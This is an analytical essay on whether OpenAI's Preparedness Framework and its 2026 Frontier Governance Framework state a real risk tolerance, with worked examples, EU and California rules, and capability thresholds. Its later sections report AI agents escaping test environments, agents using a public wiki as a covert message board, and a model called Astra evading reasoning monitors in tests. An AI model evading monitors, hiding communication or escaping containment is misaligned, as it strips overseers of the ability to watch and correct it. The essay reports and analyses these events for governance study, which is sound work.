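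This explanation works better for some criteria than for others. Companies may need new methods to show that their safeguards keep risk below a limit, but they don't need them to choose the limit or ask a regulator about it. An earlier xAI draft policy suggests that companies can already set limits. On the July 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute published scores for xAI of 75% for a partly numerical tolerance, 50% for a fully numerical one, and 57% for tolerance as a whole. xAI replaced the draft in August 2025, and its total in the later study, which used stricter criteria, was 13%. A company can publish a limit before it can measure itself against it, though it may have good reasons not to.

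### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies from A to F. In the Summer 2026 edition of its grades, it gave OpenAI a C overall, down from C+ six months earlier, and a C+ for its safety framework. Anthropic got a B- for its framework, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, but a panel of seven outside experts assigned the grades. The grades are therefore only partly independent of SaferAI's work. Each expert could weight the indicators as they chose, and a single grade covers everything from identifying risks to governance, so the C+ is weak evidence of what the panel thought of OpenAI's risk tolerance.

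In its written findings, the institute notes that OpenAI's thresholds are mostly qualitative and that OpenAI does not clearly link them to specific tests or numbers. It recommends that OpenAI make the thresholds "measurable, risk-tiered, and externally enforceable" and promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. It gave Google DeepMind and Meta similar advice about measurable thresholds, and told Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

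These recommendations overlap with SaferAI's request, but they are less specific. OpenAI could make its thresholds measurable by publishing the exact test scores that count as High or Critical without revealing how much risk it accepts. The institute also uses the term "risk tolerance" more loosely. Under the heading "Setting a Risk Tolerance", its evidence sheet lists OpenAI's definition of severe harm and similar ones from Anthropic and xAI, none of which includes a numerical probability.

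The sheet draws on Anthropic's main safety policy and a separate compliance document, but for OpenAI it lists only Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has sections on risk tiers and on how the company decides whether to accept a risk. Stelling and her co-authors finished scoring before February 2026, so their 16% isn't based on that document either.

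## Whether OpenAI's wording already sets a limit

The strongest reply to the objection is that OpenAI already states a tolerance in words when it promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If that is right, the objection fails at its second premise, that a developer who states no limit implicitly sets one through its choice of safeguards.

A limit stated in words has to rule something out, even if it includes no number. Two people who agree on how dangerous a release would be should also be able to agree on whether the wording permits it.

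### The size of a severe harm

OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets a size (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars) but no probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of helping someone kill 5,000 people, and another has a 1 in 20 chance. The first would contribute to an average of 0.5 deaths a year, and the second to 250. The definition doesn't distinguish between them, because the harm is the same size in both cases.

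OpenAI's framework lets its leadership accept residual risk, so the acceptable probability of severe harm must be above zero. OpenAI promises to "evaluate the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" with its safeguards in place, but it doesn't say what likelihood would be too high.

The definition is also imprecise about the amount of harm. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and it is unclear whether many small incidents count together. If criminals used a model to attack 300 hospitals and ten patients died in each attack, 3,000 people would die, but the deaths from any single attack would fall far short of thousands. OpenAI would probably count the attacks together, because its account of the dangers at the High level mentions the frequency of terror attacks and the volume of cyberattacks.

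The definition works better as a rule about what the framework covers. OpenAI writes that it set "a high bar" so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work also deals with smaller harms. That division is reasonable, but an attack that killed 500 people and cost $50 billion would fall below the bar, so no limit in the framework would apply to it.

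The framework's entry criteria also exclude whole kinds of harm. The 2023 trial version tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe and do. OpenAI dropped it in Version 2, saying that persuasion risks don't meet the criteria and that many of them need solutions from society as a whole. Stelling and colleagues object that OpenAI doesn't explain why the categories it excludes fail its criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical reason for excluding persuasion, the rule that a harm must be immediate or irreversible, and considers it a mistake. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests might do damage slowly, but the people it persuaded might see no reason to stop it. In 2026, OpenAI included a risk tier for harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which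 also defines harm differently.

### What "sufficiently minimize" could mean

Since "severe harm" sets no maximum probability, the reply depends mostly on "sufficiently minimize". The phrase has at least three plausible meanings.

"Minimize" suggests that OpenAI must reduce risk as far as practicable, stopping only when the burden of another step would far outweigh its benefit. OpenAI gives this reading some support by asking the Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk.

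The word "sufficiently" suggests a fixed level that the risk must fall below. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI refers to keeping residual risks "at acceptable levels", which also suggests such a level. This reading fits thezvi's interpretation that the requirement is roughly equivalent to the 2023 rule that safeguards had to bring a model's risk down to medium.

Alternatively, the risk may count as sufficiently minimized whenever the Safety Advisory Group is confident that it is. OpenAI lists what the group must consider but doesn't say how to weigh it. In its announcement of Version 2, OpenAI describes the group as advising leadership on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy".

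The ambiguity matters because the three meanings can lead to different decisions, as a hypothetical deployment shows. Suppose a new model has High capability in biology, and OpenAI's staff estimate that a public release without safeguards would create a 4% chance per year of an attack that kills 5,000 people. They can choose from three packages of safeguards, each stricter than the last. To compare costs with benefits, they value a life at $10 million, so preventing an attack is worth $50 billion.

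| Safeguards | Yearly chance of an attack | Added cost per year | Value of the added protection per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – | – |
| Basic: refusals and filters | 0.5% | $20 million | $1.75 billion |
| Extended: basic, plus identity checks and human review | 0.2% | $30 million | $150 million |
| Restricted: extended, with access only for approved laboratories | 0.05% | $2 billion | $75 million |

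If OpenAI has to reduce risk as far as is practicable, it must add the identity checks and human review, which are worth five times what they cost. It does not have to restrict access to approved laboratories, because that would cost about 27 times what it is worth, mostly in lost sales. OpenAI would therefore release the model to the public with the extended safeguards and accept a 0.2% chance of an attack per year.

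If OpenAI has to keep the risk below a fixed level of 0.1% per year, the extended safeguards aren't enough. It would have to restrict the model to approved laboratories, however much revenue it lost.

If the standard is the Safety Advisory Group's confidence, the group could recommend a public release with only the basic safeguards because testers had struggled to get past the filters and a rival's model already offered similar help. Different members could insist on identity checks given the same evidence, and OpenAI would have kept to its wording in both cases.

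The accepted risk varies tenfold depending on the meaning, from an average of 2.5 deaths a year to 25, even though the model and the risk estimates stay the same. No meaning is always the strictest. A fixed level of 1% would permit the basic safeguards, while the practicability rule would not. But the practicability rule has no ceiling, so if every safeguard were ruinously expensive, a company could release the model at 4% and still have done everything practicable.

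### Whether OpenAI narrows the meaning

In an appendix on safeguards, OpenAI writes that it can show its safeguards are sufficient by addressing "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. For each vector, it needs at least one supporting claim, for example that monitors would catch the misuse in time. Under this approach, OpenAI could not release a model while it knew of a plausible route to severe harm and had not addressed it. That is a real constraint, although OpenAI presents the appendix as illustrative.

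However, the supporting claims rely on more undefined terms. Monitors have to stop malicious users "within an acceptable time frame" and before they cause "an unacceptable scale of harm". Stelling and colleagues point out that a safeguard target is meant to define what counts as sufficient. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* likewise finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against either misuse or misalignment.

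OpenAI probably has more precise standards internally, because its process requires staff to set a target for each safeguard. The framework doesn't publish those targets, but OpenAI has since published some figures for monitoring. In August 2026, it said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged worrying activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Nobody can derive a limit on risk from how quickly OpenAI intends to react without also knowing how often monitors miss something and how much damage a model could do in an hour, which OpenAI's figures don't cover.

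A defender could also point out that the law relies on vague words. Courts decide whether a driver took "reasonable" care without stating an acceptable probability of a crash. But judges are independent of the driver, and their published decisions guide later cases. OpenAI similarly promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, which could gradually clarify what "sufficiently minimize" means. However, it may redact or summarise what it publishes, and its leadership both appoints the Safety Advisory Group and makes the final decision. thezvi concludes that the matter is up to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

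### The clause on competitors

Even if OpenAI chose one meaning, its framework would still let it lower its safeguard requirements in an area if another company developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a model raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI included the requirement to stay more protective in order to "avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

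The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Stelling and colleagues object more specifically that the clause makes the risk OpenAI accepts depend on the tolerance of other companies. They want OpenAI to choose its own tolerance in advance and base its safeguards on that. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also indicated in their frameworks that they compare their models' risk with that of competitors' models.

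There are reasons to want such a clause. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general because it captures how much danger a model adds. Stelling and her co-authors cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which notes that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. thezvi thinks the clause creates good incentives if everyone can agree which capabilities are dangerous. A reckless company would gain less because competitors could follow it, and OpenAI would have to draw attention to what that company had done.

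How much the clause permits depends on what counts as a meaningful increase. Suppose OpenAI has released the invented biology model with the extended safeguards, and the model carries a 0.2% chance of an attack per year. A rival then releases an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards, which adds a 4% chance. The combined chance is about 4.2%. If OpenAI drops its identity checks and human review, the chance from its model rises to 0.5% and the combined chance to about 4.5%, or slightly less if some attackers would have used the rival's model anyway.

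An extra 0.3 percentage points looks small next to a total of 4.2%, but it means an average of 15 more deaths a year and makes OpenAI's own contribution two and a half times as large. OpenAI's wording would support either calling that increase meaningful or dismissing it. A company that had capped its own contribution at 0.3% would have to keep the checks.

The clause against a race to the bottom prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but still lets it weaken its safeguards to nearly that company's level. If a rival stopped 50% of attempts at misuse, OpenAI could in principle go from stopping 99% to stopping 51%, provided it judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could weaken their safeguards. Stelling and her co-authors are therefore right that the clause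 ties OpenAI's limit to its competitors, although the limit does not simply match theirs.

Comparing safeguards is also hard when each company judges its own. thezvi worries that two companies could each call the other reckless, or that OpenAI could use a rival's release as an excuse even if the rival's model was well behind its own. To prevent this, thezvi proposes that OpenAI name the other company and that a trusted outside party compare the two models. OpenAI's model would have to be no more capable than the rival's, and its protections would have to include all of the rival's and more.

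OpenAI can also take competitors into account without meeting these conditions. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI's rules require it to acknowledge publicly when it lowers its required safeguards, but not when the group accepts the planned safeguards partly because of a rival's model. A competitor's carelessness could therefore affect a release without any announcement.

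### The thresholds OpenAI described to the OECD

The best evidence that OpenAI has a real tolerance is outside the framework, in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme started by the G7 countries, AI developers answer standard questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the answers. OpenAI's report came out on 15 April 2025, the date on Version 2 of the framework.

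OpenAI wrote that it evaluates risks by their likelihood and their potential impact on users, the public and the company. It then compares them with "defined risk thresholds" and sorts them into three groups. Acceptable risks are "within tolerance". Others require mitigation. Unacceptable risks are "above tolerance", and OpenAI must redesign the system, escalate the decision or avoid the risk. This closely resembles the two-threshold system that many other industries use. SaferAI's study gave OpenAI no credit for it because the researchers scored only safety frameworks.

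In its answers on how it classifies and evaluates risk, OpenAI gave no threshold, such as a probability, amount of damage or test score, for moving a risk from one category to another. It did list some quantities it measures, such as how often a system's outputs are flagged and how performance differs between demographic groups. These are useful for managing a product, but they don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI added that some risks are hard to quantify, and that a risk acceptable in one product may be high in another. It may therefore have many tolerances rather than one.

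It is less clear whether the thresholds cover catastrophic risk. OpenAI described the three groups as part of its "enterprise risk framework", and its examples of risk types were compliance, security, reputational and operational risks, which any large company might track. It described the Preparedness Framework separately, using the familiar requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk. But OpenAI also said the enterprise framework draws on its preparedness work, and it listed help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks among its concerns about AI systems.

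Catastrophic risks therefore seem to pass through the company-wide process in some form. But OpenAI never said that a particular threshold applies to severe harm, or that such a threshold could block a release that the Safety Advisory Group had approved. The report also doesn't fully match the policy of the time. OpenAI told the OECD that it graded "post-mitigation risk" in a scorecard, a feature of the 2023 trial version that Version 2 had dropped.

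### How much of the premise survives

The claim that OpenAI sets its limit silently needs correction, because OpenAI's wording imposes some constraints. The company must have safeguards before it deploys a High model, and it cannot use the clause on competitors to become less careful than they are. The OECD report also suggests that OpenAI may have chosen internal limits deliberately, and its safeguards may follow from a tolerance that it has not published.

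The central part of the premise still holds, because OpenAI could accept either a 0.5% or a 0.05% yearly chance of the same attack and describe the risk as sufficiently minimized. Outsiders still have to infer how much risk it accepts from the safeguards it chooses.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In the new version, even without choosing a number, OpenAI could say whether the cost of a safeguard is ever a reason not to use it. Outsiders would then know whether "sufficiently minimize" means reducing risk as far as is practicable or keeping it below a fixed level.

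## What the law requires and what OpenAI published in 2026

OpenAI adopted the Preparedness Framework voluntarily, so it can leave "sufficiently minimize" undefined. But the European Union and California now require the company to explain how it manages severe risks. A numerical limit would answer SaferAI's objection. Neither set of rules requires one, though the European rules come closer.

The idea of a published limit goes back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, voluntarily committed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, so a company could keep its promise without working out what probability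 of disaster would be intolerable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies, the same twelve that SaferAI scored.

### What the EU code asks of signatories

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a *Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists OpenAI as a signatory and accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

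The code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model. For each one, the company develops scenarios, tests the model and must "estimate the probability and severity of harm". This resembles what SaferAI wants, but the code allows the estimates to be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". A signatory can therefore express probability in a single word, as in one of the code's examples, which combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

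The code deals with limits on risk, as distinct from estimates of it, under the heading of acceptance criteria. It requires signatories to "describe and justify" how they will determine whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, a company must define tiers "in terms of model capabilities". Adding risk estimates to a tier is optional. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method ensures that the risk is acceptable. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable.

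The company must also leave a safety margin for mistakes in testing, later improvements in the model, and people getting around the safeguards. With a numerical limit, the margin is easy to calculate. A company that accepted a 1% chance of disaster per year, and thought its estimates might be five times too low, would keep its estimated risk below 0.2%. With capability tiers, a company can create a margin by applying a tier's safeguards before the model has clearly reached that tier. This protects against underestimating the model's capabilities, but it doesn't show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

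The invented biology model from the previous section, with its 0.5% or 0.2% yearly chance of a deadly attack, shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose a company defines suitable capability tiers and adds one of these criteria:

| Acceptance criterion | Basic safeguards (0.5%) | Extended safeguards (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests, and filters catch most of the rest | Acceptable | Acceptable |
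| A severe attack is "unlikely" | Depends on who judges | Depends on who judges |
| The yearly chance of a severe attack is below 0.3% | Not acceptable | Acceptable |

Any of the three criteria could fit the code's wording if the company justified it well enough, but only the last would let two people who agreed on the risk also agree on the decision.

The code also requires the overall systemic risk to be acceptable, which is hard to judge without numbers. If a company estimates a 0.2% yearly chance of severe harm from each of the four risks, the total is about 0.8%. If it calls each risk "low", there is no obvious way to tell whether the total is also low.

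### What California requires

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of the following:

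- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law specifies the size of the harm precisely but not its probability, since "foreseeable and material" could describe a risk of 1% or 0.01%.

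Developers of the largest models must publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, and review whether their safeguards are adequate before a release or extensive internal use. It doesn't have to state how much risk they accept. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, which set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 deaths, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these frameworks.

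SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether it has done so. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of the framework. A company that promised to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below 0.1% could face penalties if its own estimate turned out to be 0.3%. If it had promised only "acceptable" risk, the state would find a violation much harder to prove. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, also warns that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions.

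The law is more useful for detecting when a company weakens its policy. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders would at least get the company's explanation.

### How OpenAI defines harm and acceptable risk

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its official framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the framework it must have under the EU code.

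The document defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. These figures closely follow California's, although OpenAI leaves out serious injuries. The omission may not matter much in practice, because the definition can also cover other severe harms.

The new threshold is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the new definition is narrower in one respect, because the deaths must come from a single incident. In the earlier example of 300 hospital attacks with ten deaths each, the campaign would reach the 50-death threshold only if OpenAI treated it as one incident.

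SaferAI had asked OpenAI to specify how many deaths count as severe harm, and the new document gives an exact number. It also partly answers the complaint about probability. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It is still developing an approach to manipulation.

But OpenAI also writes that it estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", and the tiers describe what a model can do. If OpenAI estimates risk only by placing a model in a tier, it is treating a measure of capability as a measure of risk. Koessler and colleagues found the same confusion in the 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's staff may well produce percentages too, but the published text doesn't make clear whether they do.

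To decide whether to accept a risk, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, reviews the tiers and adds safety margins. For example, it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, as it later did with Astra in biology. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI won't deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk".

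| What a stated risk tolerance needs | What OpenAI published in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Size of the harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Highest acceptable probability | Not stated |
| Period of time | Not stated |
| Rule for when the risk is too high | No deployment without further safeguards |
| Reasons for accepting a risk | OpenAI says it documents them for each model |

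The rule against deployment clarifies "sufficiently minimize" by referring to levels that a risk can exceed, which fits better with a fixed maximum than with reducing risk only as far as is practicable. But OpenAI doesn't say what the maximum is, which makes its wording circular. A risk that is too high needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize it, and the natural test of whether they do is whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

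The document also has no equivalent of the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model. If OpenAI used that clause for a model covered by the new document, it would still have to find the remaining risk acceptable. This requirement adds a meaningful check only if OpenAI's idea of acceptable risk doesn't depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's rule on continuing development is weaker than the EU code's. The code allows a signatory to continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable. OpenAI says it may approve continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't explicitly promise to stop when the risk is too high.

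### The three tiers compared with High and Critical

OpenAI describes three tiers for each of three risks. For cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, the upper two tiers closely match the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Match with High and Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Gives help similar to public resources, or technical help with known methods | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Tier 2 matches High; Tier 3 matches Critical |
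| CBRN weapons | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | Helps a person with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human help | Tier 2 matches High; Tier 3 matches Critical |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow tests | Works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms leading experts, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control | No direct match |

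OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a fourth risk but describes no tiers for it, and calls its approach exploratory.

The capability levels hardly changed, even though the number of deaths that counts as severe fell by a factor of at least 40. Smaller harms are generally easier to cause, so less capable models should need safeguards under the new definition. This mismatch suggests that OpenAI didn't derive the levels from either definition of harm.

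Another possible explanation is that OpenAI accepts a higher probability of a smaller harm. For example, a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 50 people and a 0.01% chance of one that kills 5,000 could both correspond to the same level of ability. The levels may also mark natural jumps in what models can do, such as when they no longer need human help.

The two documents can lead to different assessments of the same model's loss-of-control risk. The nearest category in the Preparedness Framework is AI self-improvement, where OpenAI rated Astra below High. Tier 2 of the new document instead includes the ability to evade monitors that read a model's reasoning, and Astra usually evaded such a monitor in one of OpenAI's tests. This result shows that a rating below High doesn't rule out a serious loss-of-control risk, though it doesn't prove that Astra is in Tier 2, which requires reliable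 evasion across a variety of tests and expert-level work.

Astra also creates a problem at the top of the cyber scale. When OpenAI announced the model's Critical rating, it said Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This closely matches Tier 3, the highest tier in the May document, but the EU code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. If Astra is in Tier 3, OpenAI needs a fourth tier to comply. This matters because a company can defend releasing a less capable model partly by pointing to what it can't do, while at the top of the scale OpenAI's case depends almost entirely on its safeguards and on a level of acceptable risk that it hasn't published.

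### What the regulator receives

Signatories must give their complete, unredacted framework to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it internally. They only need to publish a summary, and may remove details that are commercially sensitive or would help people defeat the safeguards.

OpenAI's complete framework probably contains much more than the public document. The code requires a framework to describe the safeguards needed at each tier, estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and include tiers for harmful manipulation. The public document includes none of these, so if OpenAI is following the code, the AI Office has them. The complete framework may also include a numerical limit on risk, but the code doesn't require one.

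OpenAI also has to send the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time it puts the model on the EU market, with a possible delay of up to 15 business days. The report must contain the company's risk estimates, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk. It must also state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

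These reports weaken the third premise of the objection, that nobody can check whether OpenAI's thresholds and safeguards are strict enough. The public still can't, but the AI Office can examine the company's reasoning and ask for more. How well it can do this depends partly on its staff. The chairs who oversaw the code's drafting worried that the office lacked the capacity to follow developments at the frontier of AI, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

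Even a complete set of documents may not keep risk at an acceptable level. In November 2025, METR (2025) released a template for a safety framework, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels" and that a company using it might not fully comply with the rules.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic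 risk received extra questions about their duties. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 companies received requests, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI was among them.

Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about July's Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In early September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a separate case, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. A few days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

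In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how their models had escaped from test environments and whether any of the targets were in the EU. Pixel Magazine's *UE prepara processos contra OpenAI e Anthropic por fugas de agentes* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 7 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. Lawyers dispute the Act's reach, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), so it may not cover these incidents.

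The inquiries are about security incidents, but they could raise the question of risk tolerance. Under the code, a company may have to update its report on a model after a serious incident if the incident undermines the case for accepting the risks. The AI Office could therefore ask OpenAI how likely it had thought such an escape was and what probability it had been willing to accept. If OpenAI had recorded only that the risk was "acceptable", the office would face the same ambiguity as the public. Unlike the public, it can demand internal documents and test the models itself, and the Commission can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers.

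## How close High and Critical sit to catastrophe

A company that publishes a limit on risk still has to decide when to start taking precautions. The second half of the objection is that OpenAI's levels trigger them too late, because a model that reaches High or Critical is already close to being able to cause a disaster.

Critics have made this objection since the framework began. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised it about the trial version in December 2023 and about Version 2 in 2025. SaferAI raised it in an early assessment in 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued the same year that OpenAI's approach was not cautious enough. Whether the critics are right depends on what a model can do at each level and how much more has to go wrong before it causes severe harm.

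### What each level describes

The table gives OpenAI's key wording from Version 2. A "zero-day" exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | Harm OpenAI attaches to it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, so that they can "create known biological or chemical threats" | Terrorist attacks with known agents become more likely and more frequent |
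| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" of a biological threat with no human help | Millions of deaths, with few defences available |
| Cybersecurity, High | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Many more attacks, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders |
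| Cybersecurity, Critical | Develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | A catastrophe caused by a single actor, through military, industrial or OpenAI's own systems |
| AI self-improvement, High | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | No direct harm, but a sign that self-improvement may be speeding up |
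| AI self-improvement, Critical | Is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or produces "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | New dangers appear faster than OpenAI can identify and control them |

In biology, a High model by definition removes much of the technical difficulty for a novice. The rest depends mostly on people, because someone still has to want to kill, get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials, do the laboratory work correctly and carry out the attack. OpenAI expects such a person to need repeated, tailored help at several stages, so it is more concerned about persistent probing than about a single harmful answer.

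A capability level can be dangerous even if several steps remain between it and catastrophe, because a model can change how hard each step is. Suppose an attacker has to complete five steps and has a 50% chance at each. About 3% of attempts would succeed. If a model makes success certain at two of the steps, 12.5% of attempts would succeed, even though the attacker is no more skilled at the other three.

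Fewer steps remain before catastrophe at Critical than at High. An expert with a new pathogen would still have to produce and release it. But if a model connected to laboratory equipment can do all the engineering itself, the main remaining step is for someone to decide to use it.

High is further from severe harm in cybersecurity. If each successful attack cost its victim $50 million, attackers would need 4,000 successes to do $200 billion of damage, and defenders would have time to notice. But OpenAI describes a shorter route, in which a High model that can also work alone for long periods might get around the monitors and isolated environments that contain it. That could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

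A person with a Critical cyber model might need only one successful attack to cause a catastrophe. For Astra, OpenAI considered a self-spreading attack through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. The financial intrusion could fall well short of the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI was planning for smaller disasters than the framework requires.

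In tests by Irregular, the outside security company, Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that would let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. On a set of short exercises, it succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evading detection. An attacker who relied on Astra would therefore have had a fair chance of being noticed, though the next model may be better at evading detection.

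AI self-improvement has the latest trigger. OpenAI's example is a generation of progress in four weeks, five times the 2024 pace. If the "several months" this pace must last means three, the model would have produced about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it met the test. OpenAI says this kind of acceleration could make its oversight inadequate, so staff might have to order a halt when they no longer understood the risks. The alternative test, a superhuman research agent, could be met sooner, but Version 2 doesn't specify how to measure it.

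Even High is demanding in this category. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 32 of them (78%) and still fell below OpenAI's pass mark for High. Debugging is only part of an engineer's job, but a model that can do this already resembles the assistant that High describes.

The objection is therefore strongest for Critical, especially in self-improvement, and weakest for High in cybersecurity. It also applies to models below High, for which the framework requires no safeguards. OpenAI dropped the trial version's low and medium levels because they had no practical role.

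### When development has to stop

SaferAI criticises the timing of the halt in development that OpenAI requires at Critical. The halt starts only once a Critical model exists, and it can end as soon as OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", whether or not anyone has shown that they work.

Testing that starts just before deployment starts late, because even an unreleased model can be dangerous. A thief could copy it, an employee could misuse it, or it could do damage on its own during a test. OpenAI commits to testing every covered model before deployment, but it commits to testing during development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before release. If the forecasts are wrong, a model could be Critical for weeks before anyone checks.

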